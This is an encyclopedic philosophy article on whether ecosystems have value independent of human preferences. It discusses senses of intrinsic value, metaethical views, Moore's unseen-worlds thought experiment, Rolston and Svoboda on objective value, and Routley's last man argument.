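# Whether ecosystems have value apart from human preferences

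## What the question asks

Whether ecosystems have value apart from human preferences is a question in environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies how humans should treat the natural world and what value it has. The field took shape in the early 1970s in Australia, Norway and the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), it began as a challenge to the assumption that humans are morally superior to other species. Much of its material is judgements people make without any philosophy. For example, a diver might return to a coral reef she once knew, find the coral dead and most of the fish gone, and say it is bad that the reef died. People who agree with her may still disagree about why the death was bad, and even about what kind of claim she has made.

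They may first disagree about whether the reef mattered only as a means. Reefs feed fishing villages, break the force of waves and attract tourists. If the death was bad only because people lost these benefits, the reef had only instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else. If the death would still be bad after someone had compensated the villagers and built a sea wall, the reef also had non-instrumental value, the value a thing has for its own sake. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott illustrates the difference in *Intrinsic Value in Nature* with the story of Edwin Pister, a Californian fishery biologist who fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a desert fish, from farms that were pumping away its groundwater. People kept asking Pister what good the fish was. For years he tried to name a use, suggesting that its kidney might hold some lesson for medicine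 because the pupfish can live in water several times saltier than the sea. Eventually he found a better reply, "What good are you?" Most people think they would still be worth something if they were of no use to anyone.

Even if the reef mattered for its own sake, its value may have depended on someone's attitudes. It may have mattered because people cared about it for itself, or it may have had mind-independent value, which would exist even if nobody had ever valued anything. Callicott (2002), in *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics*, remarks that a person could value an old worn-out shoe for its own sake. The shoe would then have non-instrumental value to that person, but hardly anyone would conclude that it had this value before the person came along.

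A final question is whether anyone can wrong the reef itself. A company that poisons a reef may wrong the people who fish there. To say that it also wrongs the reef is to say that the reef has moral standing, meaning that people can wrong it and owe it duties. McShane (2009), in *Environmental Ethics*, holds that a thing has standing if moral agents ought to consider its interests when they deliberate. Something can therefore have non-instrumental value without having standing. A painting may be worth preserving for its own sake although it has no interests to consider, and the reef may be like the painting. Philosophers disagree about how far standing extends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* describes some who extend it to sentient animals, some to every living organism, and others who include rivers, species and ecosystems.

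### Three senses of "intrinsic value"

Writers on the subject often conflate these matters by asking whether nature has "intrinsic value". John O'Neill's *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* (1992) distinguishes three senses of the phrase. The first is non-instrumental value. The second, which comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, is the value a thing has solely because of its intrinsic properties, roughly those that do not consist in relations to other things. The third is objective value, which a thing has regardless of how anyone values it. Asserting that this mind-independent value exists means taking a position on the nature of value in general.

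A rare thing can have intrinsic value in one sense and lack it in another. If the diver's reef was the last of its type, some people will have treasured it for that reason. This value was non-instrumental, since they need not have wanted to use the reef for anything. But rarity depends on the absence of other such reefs, so the value cannot come from the reef's internal properties alone. The same is true of untouched wilderness. The conservationist John Muir opposed damming the Hetch Hetchy valley in California, arguing that wild mountain parks should bear no marks of human work. O'Neill points out that this makes the valley's value depend on a relation to human beings, namely their absence, without making the valley a means of satisfying human wants.

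Objective value can also be instrumental. O'Neill gives the example of a gardener who says that mild winters are good for greenfly. This is true however much the gardener detests greenfly, so the goodness is objective. It is also instrumental, because a mild winter is good for greenfly only as a means to their thriving. Greenfly have a good of their own, meaning that things can go better or worse for the insects themselves. O'Neill thinks that ant colonies and ecosystems have such goods too, but that no duty follows from this alone, so the gardener can know exactly what makes greenfly flourish and still spray them.

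Confusing the senses of "intrinsic value" produces bad arguments. O'Neill discusses one which concludes that rarity has no place in environmental ethics, because environmental ethics ascribes intrinsic value to natural objects and the value of rare things is not intrinsic, since rarity is a relation. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise concerns non-instrumental value and the second concerns value from internal properties. Green avoids the difficulty by giving up the word "intrinsic" and argues that most value in nature is objective but extrinsic.

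The ambiguity has persisted since O'Neill's paper. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, blames it for part of the stalemate over whether biodiversity has intrinsic value. She distinguishes three senses, which differ slightly from O'Neill's. "Weak" intrinsic value is only non-instrumental value. "Kantian" intrinsic value comes with moral standing, and "Moorean" intrinsic value belongs objectively to states of affairs because of their internal properties. The choice of sense affects what people must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on environmental ethics defines intrinsic value as non-instrumental value and reports that it is commonly agreed that a thing with such value gives moral agents a direct duty, other things being equal, to protect it or at least not damage it. Morrow denies that weak intrinsic value creates such direct duties.

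### Ecosystems, species and biodiversity

What sort of thing died also matters. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of Terms* defines an ecosystem as a changing complex of plants, animals and micro-organisms and their non-living surroundings, "interacting as a functional unit". By this definition, the reef includes limestone and seawater as well as corals and fish, and some of its members can outlive it.

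On the everyday biological definition, a species is a population of organisms that are genetically very similar and can interbreed to produce fertile offspring. Some biologists instead count two organisms as members of one species if both belong to the smallest group that shares a common ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* cites a review of 89 published studies in which switching to this ancestry-based definition raised the number of species by nearly half, with increases of 87 per cent for mammals and nearly 260 per cent for lichens.

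Biodiversity is the variety of living things, and researchers often measure it by the number of species. The Convention's definition is wider and includes variation within species and among ecosystems. On either definition, biodiversity is a property of a collection, just as the range of ages in a school is a property of the school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* notes that people also use the word for the collection itself, which invites confusion. Morrow, who calls biodiversity "property-like rather than object-like", gives a case in which the difference matters. If a species of fish disappears from one reef but survives on others, the first reef has become less diverse although no species has gone extinct. If that loss is bad, it must be bad for some reason other than extinction.

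Biodiversity is a property, and a property has no interests and nothing can go well or badly for it. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could wrong biodiversity, even if people can wrong the animals that make up a diverse community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biodiversity* quotes a group who think it "disputable" whether variability can have intrinsic value at all. Researchers also disagree about how to measure biodiversity. Newman and Peres-Neto treat it as an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people keep disputing because the dispute is partly about values, and they argue that no single metric can be definitive. More variety also doesn't necessarily mean more wildness, since adding a farming system to a desert can raise the number of species there.

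### Four accounts of the judgement

Metaethics is the study of what value judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. The diver does not need a theory about this. *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?* (Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, 2019) cites research suggesting that ordinary people treat some of their moral beliefs, but not others, as objective. Philosophers have tried to be more consistent, and their main answers give her sentence quite different meanings.

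Value realists hold that some value judgements are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin split the moral version of this view into three claims: moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false, some of them are true, and the standards that make them true do not get their authority from what any actual or imagined judge believes, feels or agrees to. A realist who sides with the diver will say that the reef's death was bad as a matter of fact, and would have been bad even if everyone had been indifferent to it. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston takes a position of this kind in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* (1994). He thinks that ecosystems were producing value before human beings existed to notice it. But as O'Neill observes, a realist can also hold that only human beings and their states have non-instrumental value. Such a realist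 will regret the reef's death only for what people have lost.

Subjectivists hold that things are valuable because of the attitudes of those who value them. For Callicott, "value" is a verb before it is a noun, and he sums up the modern view as "No valuing subject, no valuable objects". On his account, the reef had non-instrumental value if someone valued it for its own sake, as the diver clearly did. Emotivists, who are also subjectivists, think that she was voicing an attitude and encouraging others to share it, not describing anything. O'Neill writes such attitudes as hurrahs and boos, and points out that an emotivist can say hurrah for the existence of natural ecosystems as easily as for human happiness. McShane reports the complaint that Callicott's theory leaves no room for mistaken valuing, since anything has value if someone values it. Callicott does allow that people give one another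 reasons to value things, as the abolitionists gave other Americans reasons to value enslaved people as ends in themselves.

On relational views, value depends on both the thing and a possible response to it. These views usually treat value as analogous to colour. On the account O'Neill sets out, grass is green if it would look green to an ideal observer in ideal conditions, so it stays green in a country where everyone is blind. Similarly, a reef is good if an ideal observer would approve of it. A reef that no diver has ever visited can then be good, and its death can be bad, although explaining what "good" means here requires mentioning observers. A more cautious version, which Rolston describes in order to reject it, gives an unseen reef only potential value, which becomes actual when someone arrives to appreciate it. Partridge (1986) argues in *Values in Nature* that the concept of value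 requires a being who is aware of the thing and to whom it matters. O'Neill suspects that the disagreement between followers of Hume and defenders of the colour analogy is largely about how to use the words "real property".

Error theorists agree with realists that value judgements claim to state objective truths, but hold that none of them succeeds. The diver means to state an objective truth about the reef's death, but on this view nothing in the world could make her sentence true. Her grief and the damage to the fishery are still real, and it would be equally mistaken to say that the death was good. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the theory its best-known defence. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin concede that environmental ethicists will probably not welcome it, though they note that some error theorists would keep using moral language as a kind of fiction.

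### The charge of human bias

People on both sides of the dispute accuse their opponents of human bias, but they mean different things by it.

Critics of traditional ethics direct the accusation at anthropocentric views, which count only human interests or give them unjustified priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on environmental ethics distinguishes a strong form, which assigns non-instrumental value to human beings alone, from a weak form, which assigns them so much more of it that their interests nearly always prevail. The Australian philosophers Richard and Val Routley called the attitude behind such views human chauvinism, meaning that it treats non-humans as inferior without sufficient justification, and Richard Routley compared it to loyalty to one's own class. People often defend human priority by citing self-consciousness, rationality and language. According to the encyclopedia's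 supplement on biodiversity preservation, critics reply that this comparison is biased because human beings chose traits typical of their own species and then ranked themselves highest. Someone who says that the reef's death was bad only for the tourist trade would face the accusation of chauvinism.

The opposite charge is that people who claim to speak for nature are projecting their own tastes onto it. Hume wrote of the mind's "propensity to spread itself on external objects", and a sceptic may suspect that the diver is projecting her liking for bright fish and clear water. The worry became practical in 1972, when the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that trees and other natural objects should have at least the legal standing of corporations, so that groups such as the Sierra Club could represent them in court. He was responding to a dispute over Walt Disney Enterprises' plan to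 build a resort for 14,000 visitors a day in a remote Californian valley. The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered that only things with interests can have legal or moral standing, because representing something means representing its interests. If he is right and a valley has no interests, its lawyer can only argue for what some people want for it.

Philosophers who defend non-human nature also make the second charge against one another. Theorists of moral standing usually name a property that confers it, such as sentience or being alive. Callicott says they chose these properties to justify a "personal ethical agenda", and cites the animal rights theorist Tom Regan, whose criterion favours "warm, furry animals". He writes that environmentalists, his own side, care about species, ecosystems and clean air and water, but not much about the welfare of every shrub and bug.

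Both charges are easier to assess once "anthropocentric" is distinguished from "anthropogenic". Value is anthropogenic if it comes from human valuing, even if the thing valued is neither human nor useful to humans. (In discussions of climate change, the word means "caused by humans".) Rolston gives the example of visitors to Yosemite who admire the giant sequoias for their age, size and majesty, without thinking of timber. If the trees' value comes from that admiration, he says, it is "anthropogenic even though it is not anthropocentric". Elliot accordingly argues that one can reject anthropocentrism completely and remain a subjectivist. Conversely, a realist who believes that human welfare is objectively the only thing that matters has an anthropocentric view of value but does not think that value is anthropogenic. *Typology of Environmental Values*, a summary of distinctions from one of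 Rolston's books, adds a sense in which all human valuing is anthropocentric, since people have only human concepts to think with. It calls that sense trivial because people can use those concepts to conclude that other creatures matter for their own sake. There is a separate dispute about how much follows from the fact that the people who debate value are all human.

The distinction between anthropogenic and anthropocentric value does not resolve the dispute between the two camps. Callicott accepts that the reef's value is anthropogenic but denies that this makes it anthropocentric. Benzoni reports that Rolston finds any theory that makes humans the source of value arrogant as well as mistaken. Humans arrived late in the history of life, and Rolston thinks it incredible that nothing had value before them.

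## Moore's two worlds that nobody will ever see

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. In *The Methods of Ethics* he went through the things, other than human qualities, that people commonly judge to be good, and found none that seemed good apart from their relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He allowed that a man may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, but he held that beauty was worth seeking only as a contribution to happiness or to the excellence of human life. He thought people who call beauty objective mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without any mind.

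G. E. Moore quoted these remarks by Sidgwick in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and disagreed. He asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world they could conceive, "simply one heap of filth". Moore stipulated that no human being had ever lived in either world or ever could. He still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. He added that anyone who could produce one or the other, and could achieve nothing better, would have a duty to produce the beautiful one. (Whether it would be wrong to destroy an unpeopled world that already exists is a separate question.) He admitted that nobody is likely to face such a choice, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people to enjoy it. But Sidgwick had made a universal claim,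 so a single exception was enough to refute it.

The comparison is close to what Moore called the method of isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes this as asking whether a universe containing only the thing in question would be good. Mountains on earth have climbers, painters and reservoirs, and it is hard to tell how much of the mountains' value depends on these. In an otherwise empty universe, nothing can owe its value to its effects or surroundings. Moore also applied the method to states of mind. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he imagined someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that do not exist. He judged that a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and company were real, partly because the person's beliefs would be false.

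Moore excluded only human beings from his two worlds. Sidgwick's claim also covered other consciousness and feeling, so a fair test of it has to exclude animals too. Otherwise a reader might prefer the beautiful world because she pictured contented deer in it and miserable rats in the other.

Moore soon weakened his verdict. In *The Ideal* he still gave unseen beauty some value, but called it "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. Nine years later, in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he went further and wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He thought it also seemed true that nothing could be intrinsically bad without feeling. If so, neither the beautiful world nor the heap of filth is intrinsically good or bad, and there is no reason to prefer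 one to the other.

Moore's later view still gives nature a role, because he believed that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses this as a formula. Let *a* be the value of admiring something beautiful, whether or not it exists, and *b* the value of the beautiful thing existing unseen. When the thing exists and causes the admiration, the combination has a further value *c*, so the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. Even if *b* is zero, *c* arises only if the thing exists. Moore could therefore say that it is better for a diver to be admiring a living reef than a perfect hallucination of one, even though a reef that nobody ever perceives has no value.

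### Whether imagining the worlds spoils the test

Readers can compare the two worlds only by imagining them, but imagining the beautiful world does not give it a spectator. A geologist can work out today how a landslide happened before there was life on land, and her thinking about it does not mean that anyone witnessed it. Moore's readers likewise do their imagining in this world, and the judgement they reach is about a world they imagine as containing no one.

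A more serious problem is that readers could easily mistake the pleasantness of imagining a world for the worth of the world itself. Moore tells them to fill one world with whatever they most admire and the other with everything "most disgusting to us", so the first is pleasant to imagine and the second is not. Disgust at filth helps people avoid disease, but there is nobody in the ugly world to fall ill. Describing both worlds neutrally, by listing only their minerals and temperatures, might remove the effect. But if the preference then disappeared, Moore could fairly reply that the description had left out the beauty. His definition of beauty does not help to settle whether the preference reflects the worth of the worlds or the experience of imagining them. He defined the beautiful as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration, so someone who calls an unseen world beautiful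 is already thinking about how good it would be to see it.

The experiment is also about beauty rather than life. A heap of filth could be full of bacteria and fungi, while mountains, sea and stars might be beautiful on a planet where almost nothing lived. Agreeing with Moore therefore does not commit anyone to a view about ecosystems, many of which, such as mudflats, are not especially beautiful.

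A reader who still prefers the beautiful world despite all this values something for its own sake, though it is of no use or interest to any human being. It does not follow that the value is mind-independent. Elliot (1996), in *Facts About Natural Values*, describes a form of subjectivism on which a thing has value for a person if, given their present attitudes, they would approve of it on contemplating it. He tests this on several claims that seem to need realism. Trilobites, which are extinct marine animals, had value long before anyone valued them, because they already had the properties he responds to today. A world in which evolution never produced consciousness can also have value, since he judges it from this world. He can say that wild nature would have had value even if he had grown up indifferent to it, because he judges his indifferent self by his present standards.

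Robin Attfield and Andrew Belsey, whom Elliot quotes, reply that he has shown how actual valuations can apply to worlds without valuers, but not how there could be values if nobody had ever valued anything. Elliot answers that the second idea, properly understood, is the same as the first. A realist will not accept this translation, because it adds something about Elliot to a claim she meant to make about the empty world. Both of them can still give Moore's verdict, so the experiment can show what people value but cannot decide between subjectivism and realism.

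### Two identical forests

In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) argued that if intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties, as the method of isolation requires, then two exactly similar things must have the same intrinsic value, whatever their circumstances and even in a universe with different laws of nature. Moore thought this excluded subjectivism, because an exact copy of a thing that pleases people here could exist in a universe where it pleased nobody. It also excludes some objective theories. If "better" meant only "more favoured by natural selection", then which of two types was better would be an objective matter, but the answer could change with the climate.

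The requirement fits ecosystems badly. Two forests could be physically identical, down to the fungi and the growth rings of the oaks, even though one has stood since the last ice age and engineers finished planting the other last year. On Moore's requirement they have exactly the same intrinsic value. Yet many people would think it worse to lose the ancient forest, and would not accept the copy as a replacement. They care about its history, which is a relation between the forest and past events. Naturalness is also a relation, as in the case of the Hetch Hetchy valley, and so is rarity. If the ancient forest was the only one of its type, it stopped being so when the engineers finished the copy, although nothing inside it had changed.

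A follower of Moore could accept the result but argue that people are relying on age as a sign of richness in an invented case where it misleads them. Age is normally a good sign, because real plantations usually lack the deep soils and dead wood of old forests. This may explain some of the preference, but it is less convincing for people who know that the copy is perfect and still want the original, as many do with paintings.

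The follower could instead say that the value belongs to a larger whole, the forest together with its ten thousand years of unbroken growth. The forest's history is internal to that whole, and the planted forest is not part of a similar one. This is consistent with Moore's principles, but the same move can turn any relation into an internal property. To make rarity internal, the whole would have to include every forest on earth. The requirement would then exclude very little, and the extra value would no longer belong to the forest that the bulldozer is about to destroy.

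Elliot offers a simpler solution, which is to separate the question of whether value is itself a relational property from the question of which properties make a thing valuable. He says that being rare and being naturally evolved could plausibly make a thing valuable, and that objectivists can accept this as readily as subjectivists can. People who prefer the ancient forest must therefore give up Moore's requirement, but they can still be realists.

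### Objective value that depends on circumstances

Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, builds a theory on this possibility. She starts from a paper by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who pointed out that people confuse the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. A thing has extrinsic value because of its relation to something else, but a person can still value it as an end, as with a mink coat or a painting. Philosophers who assume that all extrinsic value is instrumental overlook such cases. When they notice that people value wilderness as an end, they conclude too quickly that its value must be intrinsic.

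Green concludes that judgements about the value of living things always depend on circumstances. In the 1970s, Cape Barren geese were in danger of extinction, so it was very important to protect every breeding pair. Some twenty years later they were common enough to be an occasional nuisance, and a particular pair mattered much less, although the birds were no different. The cane toad has negative value in Australia because it threatens many other species there, but its value would be enormous if it were the only predator of a beetle that was overrunning the world. Green still counts this value as objective, because living things have goods of their own whether or not anyone cares about them. A marsh that many species depend on would be useful to them even if there were no people.

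Anyone who holds that all value comes from something else has to explain where it ultimately comes from. Green suggests that the biosphere may be the one exception, with unconditioned value that it passes on to whatever contributes to its health. Her main reason is that the biosphere is the precondition for life and for value in general. This is a weak reason, since being a precondition for something valuable is a way of being useful. She also recognizes that the icy wastes of Antarctica may contribute nothing to the biosphere's health, in which case their value, like that of beautiful rock formations, depends on creatures able to appreciate them. In Moore's beautiful world, then, the trees would have value without spectators but the sunsets would not. Green ends the paper by saying she is not convinced that the view is the most coherent one overall, because it attributes too little value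 to humans and the higher animals.

The value does at least seem to depend on circumstances. Anyone who thinks the last river of its kind in a region deserves more protection than one of fifty like it accepts this. The claim that the value is also objective needs a separate argument, and Holmes Rolston offers the best-known one.

### Rolston's case for value without valuers

Rolston starts with humans, who certainly value things, and works outwards, asking at each stage whether there is a good reason to stop. He does not think it plausible to stop at humans. A free-tail bat, for example, leaves a cave in Texas in total darkness, catches between 500 and 1,000 insects an hour, and finds her way back to nurse her pup. She values the insects and the pup whether or not any human is involved.

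Rolston extends the argument to plants, which feel nothing. A tree repairs its wounds, makes toxins against grazing animals, and resists death. He regards its genes as a set of standards because they distinguish the state the tree is in from the state it ought to be in. He grants that nothing matters *to* the tree, but argues that sunlight and nutrients matter *for* it. He thinks it hardly makes sense to say that the tree benefits from them and then ask whether they are valuable to it. Critics say that he commits the naturalistic fallacy by drawing a conclusion about value from biological facts. He answers that facts about what benefits a tree are already facts about value.

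Rolston treats a species as a form of life that maintains itself over time by replacing its members, and he thinks it defends its identity much as an organism does. When a wolf kills an elk, that elk suffers, but the species gains because the surviving elk are harder to catch.

He concedes that ecosystems are different, since they have no brain, genome or skin and do not defend themselves against injury. But he argues that it is a mistake to demand these things of an ecosystem, because it is a community, not an organism. Its importance lies in what it produces. Over geological time, evolving ecosystems have raised the number of species on earth from none to five million or more, and eventually produced creatures that can value things. He calls this productive capacity systemic value, and finally ascribes it to the earth as a whole. He says there can be "value without valuers", just as there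 can be history without historians.

Rolston's opponents usually resist the step from bats to plants. The ethicist Peter Singer holds that where nothing is felt there is "nothing to be taken into account". O'Neill's gardener similarly knows what is good for greenfly and sprays them anyway. But the step from species to ecosystems looks weaker still, because there Rolston changes his criterion. Up to that point a thing had value because it maintained and defended a good of its own. Ecosystems, by his own account, do not do this, and he credits them with value because they produce valuable things. Ordinarily that would be instrumental value. Rolston compares an ecosystem to a goose that lays golden eggs and says it would be a mistake to value the goose only instrumentally. This is true, but a goose has a life of her own to defend. The comparison fails for a machine that makes golden eggs, and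 it would have to work equally well there to support his claim about ecosystems.

### Whether there could be evidence

In *Why there is no Evidence for the Intrinsic Value of Non-humans*, Svoboda (2011) makes a more general argument against Rolston's position. By intrinsic value he means a mind-independent property that a thing has regardless of its relations. He imagines two natural worlds that are alike except that some non-human things in world A have this value and nothing non-human in world B does. Hubert, an investigator, explores both as thoroughly as he likes. Since every tree in A has an exact counterpart in B, Hubert cannot learn by observation which trees are valuable. According to Svoboda, people are in Hubert's position in the actual world, which might be like A or like B.

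Svoboda argues that people are justified in believing that non-human things have such value only if they have evidence for it. The evidence would have to come from a faculty of intuition or from an inference based on what they can observe. He says that humans have no such faculty, and that the inference fails because the same observable properties could exist in a world without the value. He concludes that the belief is unjustified but does not claim that it is false.

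Rolston could reply that there is no such world as B. If the value in question is simply the good of the tree, then a world with the same healthy trees contains the same value, and Hubert can detect it by examining leaves and bark. Svoboda rejects the suggestion that value is observable, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone who sees children set fire to a cat sees the flames and the writhing, but not an additional property of wrongness. The example is less convincing for trees, since botanists can observe that a tree is failing. But on Rolston's reply, Hubert would know which trees were flourishing and still not know why he should care. Elliot complains that Rolston sometimes seems to reduce value to facts about biological goals, in which case the claim that an organism's flourishing has value may merely repeat those facts.

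A better reply for Rolston is that Svoboda demands too much of evidence. Moore held that exactly similar things must have the same intrinsic value in his sense. He called this "must" unconditional, but said he could not see how to derive it from any law of logic. He compared it to the fact that any patch of colour exactly like a yellow patch must also be yellow. On this view, world B is impossible even though its description contains no contradiction. Svoboda responds to a similar claim in Moore's later work by saying that only logical possibility is at issue, and that A and B are logically possible. Even if they are, evidence rarely excludes every alternative that can be described consistently. For example, there is no contradiction in a world where people behave exactly as they do here and feel nothing, but few would conclude that nobody has evidence of other people's pain.

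Svoboda's argument also applies to humans. Hubert could not tell our world from an otherwise identical one in which human suffering has no mind-independent importance. Svoboda writes in his introduction that people have no good reason to believe that *anything* has value of this sort. A realist who thinks that human welfare matters objectively therefore cannot use the argument against the objective value of forests and keep her own view, and she needs the same defence against it as Rolston does.

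That defence would probably have to rest on considered judgements about cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Moore called moral knowledge intuitive only in the sense that people do not infer it from other knowledge, and he denied that intuitions are infallible. Svoboda instead assumes that intuition would be a special faculty for perceiving unobservable properties. Philosophers who defend views similar to Moore's today often add that intuitive judgements have to fit together. By this standard there is some evidence for value in unpeopled nature, but it is much weaker than the evidence that pain is bad. Hardly anyone changes their mind about whether pain is bad, whereas Moore gave one answer about unseen beauty in 1903 and apparently the opposite one in 1912.

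Elliot thinks that environmentalists can leave the matter unresolved, because nothing practical depends on it. He imagines Jack, an objectivist, and Jill, a subjectivist, disagreeing about whether a rainforest has value for its own sake. Jill can draw Jack's attention to the forest's diversity, look for inconsistencies in his other views, or teach him more about what lives there, and Jack can do the same with her. Jack will describe these as ways of finding out the truth and Jill as ways of changing attitudes, but both can use the same arguments.

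Green disagrees. She says people are content to let the market distribute comedy because they think there is no fact about what is funny, but they insist that competent authorities control poisons. If they thought of wilderness's value as they think of comedy, she argues, they would leave it to majority taste, and a wild river that most people saw as a leech-filled ditch would have no value. Elliot's version of subjectivism avoids this consequence because he explicitly denies that a thing's value depends on how many people value it. Jill can campaign for the river however badly she is outnumbered. A town can also protect a popular scenic view without deciding that beauty is objective. But suppose a later generation stops caring about wild rivers. Jill can call their values corrupt and they can call hers sentimental, each by their own standards, whereas if Jack is right, at least one side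 is mistaken.

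## The last man who destroys the living world

Moore asked which of two empty worlds it would be better to have. Seventy years later, in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Richard Routley (1973) asked whether an act would be wrong. He imagined the last person to survive the collapse of the world system, who kills every animal and plant he can, "painlessly if you like, as at the best abattoirs". Nobody will be left to miss what he destroys, but Routley thought the man would still be acting wrongly.

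The question grew out of a political campaign against wood-chipping in the native forests of Australia's east coast. Richard and Val Routley (later Richard Sylvan and Val Plumwood), who worked at the Australian National University, joined the campaign (Mathews 2010, *Environmental Philosophy*). They came to think that the whole Western tradition shared the forestry industry's basic assumption that only human beings matter.

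Routley called this assumption the freedom principle. Under this principle, people should be able to do as they wish, provided that they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. He took the wording from a summary of Western liberalism in a 1972 book on economic growth. The last man follows the principle because no other people are left for him to harm. If he nevertheless acts wrongly, the principle is false. Routley believed that the principle was central to Western ethical systems, so he concluded that people needed a new ethic.

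Someone could try to save the principle by adding that people must not destroy natural resources wilfully. Routley meant his companion case, the last people, to block this move. The last people are very numerous, and they know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They kill all the wild animals humanely, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land intensively and turn the remaining forests into quarries or plantations. They may believe that this is the way to salvation, or they may need the work to keep their minds off their extinction. Routley thought that they too behaved badly, even though they are not vandals. In a longer paper published in 1980, he and Val Routley set the two cases beside several others, including one in which the last man is an industrialist.

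The 1973 paper does not mention intrinsic value, although philosophers usually present the last man as an argument for the intrinsic value of nature. Hyde (2018) notes in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?* that Val Routley introduced the concept in a book review two years later. The couple then made intrinsic value central to their ethic in the 1980 paper.

### From a wrong act to mind-independent value

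The full argument that people now associate with the case has seven steps:

1. It is wrong for the last man to destroy the living world.
2. If it is wrong to destroy a thing, and there is no other reason why it is wrong, then the thing has non-instrumental value.
3. There is no other reason why it is wrong to destroy the living world.
4. So the living world has non-instrumental value.
5. It would have kept this value after the man's death, when nobody would be left to value anything.
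6. If a thing can have value when nobody is left to value it, its value does not depend on anyone's valuing.
7. So the value of the living world is mind-independent.

The part of the argument up to non-instrumental value comes from Peterson and Sandin's *The last man argument revisited* (2013). According to Kaarlaakso's *Vain yksi heistä selviytyi* (2025), a Finnish thesis on the last man, they call step 2 the wrongness-value principle. They accept it and think the Routleys must too, although the Routleys never state it. Peterson and Sandin object to step 3, which they consider the weakest step.

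Many people go on to the stronger conclusion without noticing that it needs further support. *Jamieson on Intrinsic Value*, a set of course notes, gives a typical version of the argument: the last sentient being destroys the planet's geology and biology, this is obviously wrong because he has destroyed something of incredible value, and so value can exist with no valuers around. But the man is himself a valuer, and he is still alive when he cuts down a forest. The argument therefore has to assume that the wrongness comes at least partly from the value the forest would have had after his death. Even if it does, the forest might owe that value to people who cared about it earlier, and then the value would not be mind-independent.

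The argument also does not establish that the man wrongs the forest. Routley himself denied that an environmental ethic has to give trees rights, since mutilating a tree can be wrong even if the tree has no right against it. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had made a similar point in 1965, writing that the duty to preserve a great painting, even if held by the last person in the universe, would not be a duty *to* the painting. The last man may therefore be doing wrong without wronging anything, in which case the forest need not have moral standing.

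### What else could explain the wrongness

Readers who condemn the last man may be thinking mainly of the animals. He kills them painlessly, but even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life, and a reader can object to this without thinking that forests have any value of their own. The Routleys recognized the problem and suggested asking again with the animals removed. The British philosopher Robin Attfield did this in 1981. In his version, which Kaarlaakso describes, a nuclear war has killed every other sentient being and the last man has a few minutes to live. He can cut down the last elm, which would otherwise save its species from extinction. No sentient life will ever evolve from it. Attfield thinks cutting it down still seems wrong.

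In her 1983 version, Mary Anne Warren imagines two viruses. One has escaped from a laboratory and will kill all animals, including humans, within weeks. The other is still in storage and would kill all plants, but so slowly that the last plant would outlive the last animal. Someone could release this second virus without anybody knowing. If leaving it in storage is better, then plants seem to have value that does not depend on any creature that feels.

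The verdict is probably less firm in these versions than in Routley's. People who think that only sentient beings matter can consistently say that felling the elm does no harm. The Routleys conceded that utilitarians of this kind must reject any version in which no sentient creature is affected. The examples can show such people that their theory conflicts with a common reaction, but not that the reaction is right.

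Removing the animals also does not settle what has value. Attfield's elm is both a single tree and the last of its species, and a man who kills everything destroys individuals, species and ecosystems together. The case of the last people is a better test for ecosystems, because they replace forests with plantations. There might be as many trees afterwards, all healthy. Someone who still thinks this would be a great loss must care about something besides the number of living plants, perhaps the forest's variety or the fact that nobody planted it.

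A different explanation appeals to the wishes of the dead. Robert Elliot argued in 1978 that some traditional theories already condemn the last people. According to preference utilitarianism, fulfilling people's desires matters even if they are not there to feel satisfaction. If Routley wants stands of mountain ash, a tall eucalypt, to exist in 2078, that is a reason for them to exist then. The last man would therefore do wrong by frustrating what earlier people wanted. If this is the whole explanation, the case does not support the claim that ecosystems have value apart from human preferences.

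Lamb (2018) argues in *The Last Man* that preference utilitarianism condemns the destruction only if people happen to have the right preferences. If they mostly wanted to be free to do as they liked, the theory would permit it. Routley had objected in 1973 that the blue whale's survival should not depend on "what humans know or what they see on television". To exclude the wishes of the dead, we can suppose that nobody in the man's world ever cared whether the forests survived. Many people would probably still condemn him, though they would be judging him as people who care about forests themselves.

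The most discussed rival explanation concerns the man's character. In 1983 the American philosopher Thomas Hill proposed asking of people who destroy nature, "What sort of person would do that?" In *Finding Value in Nature*, Hill (2006) illustrates the approach with an ungrateful heir who waits until the mourners have left and then spits on his grandmother's grave. He harms nobody and violates nobody's rights, but his attitude is bad. Hill thought that people who strip-mine a hillside or log old redwoods often show a similar lack of humility, gratitude or feeling for beauty. Altshuler groups this approach with others that explain the limits on how people may treat nature by features of human beings rather than of nature.

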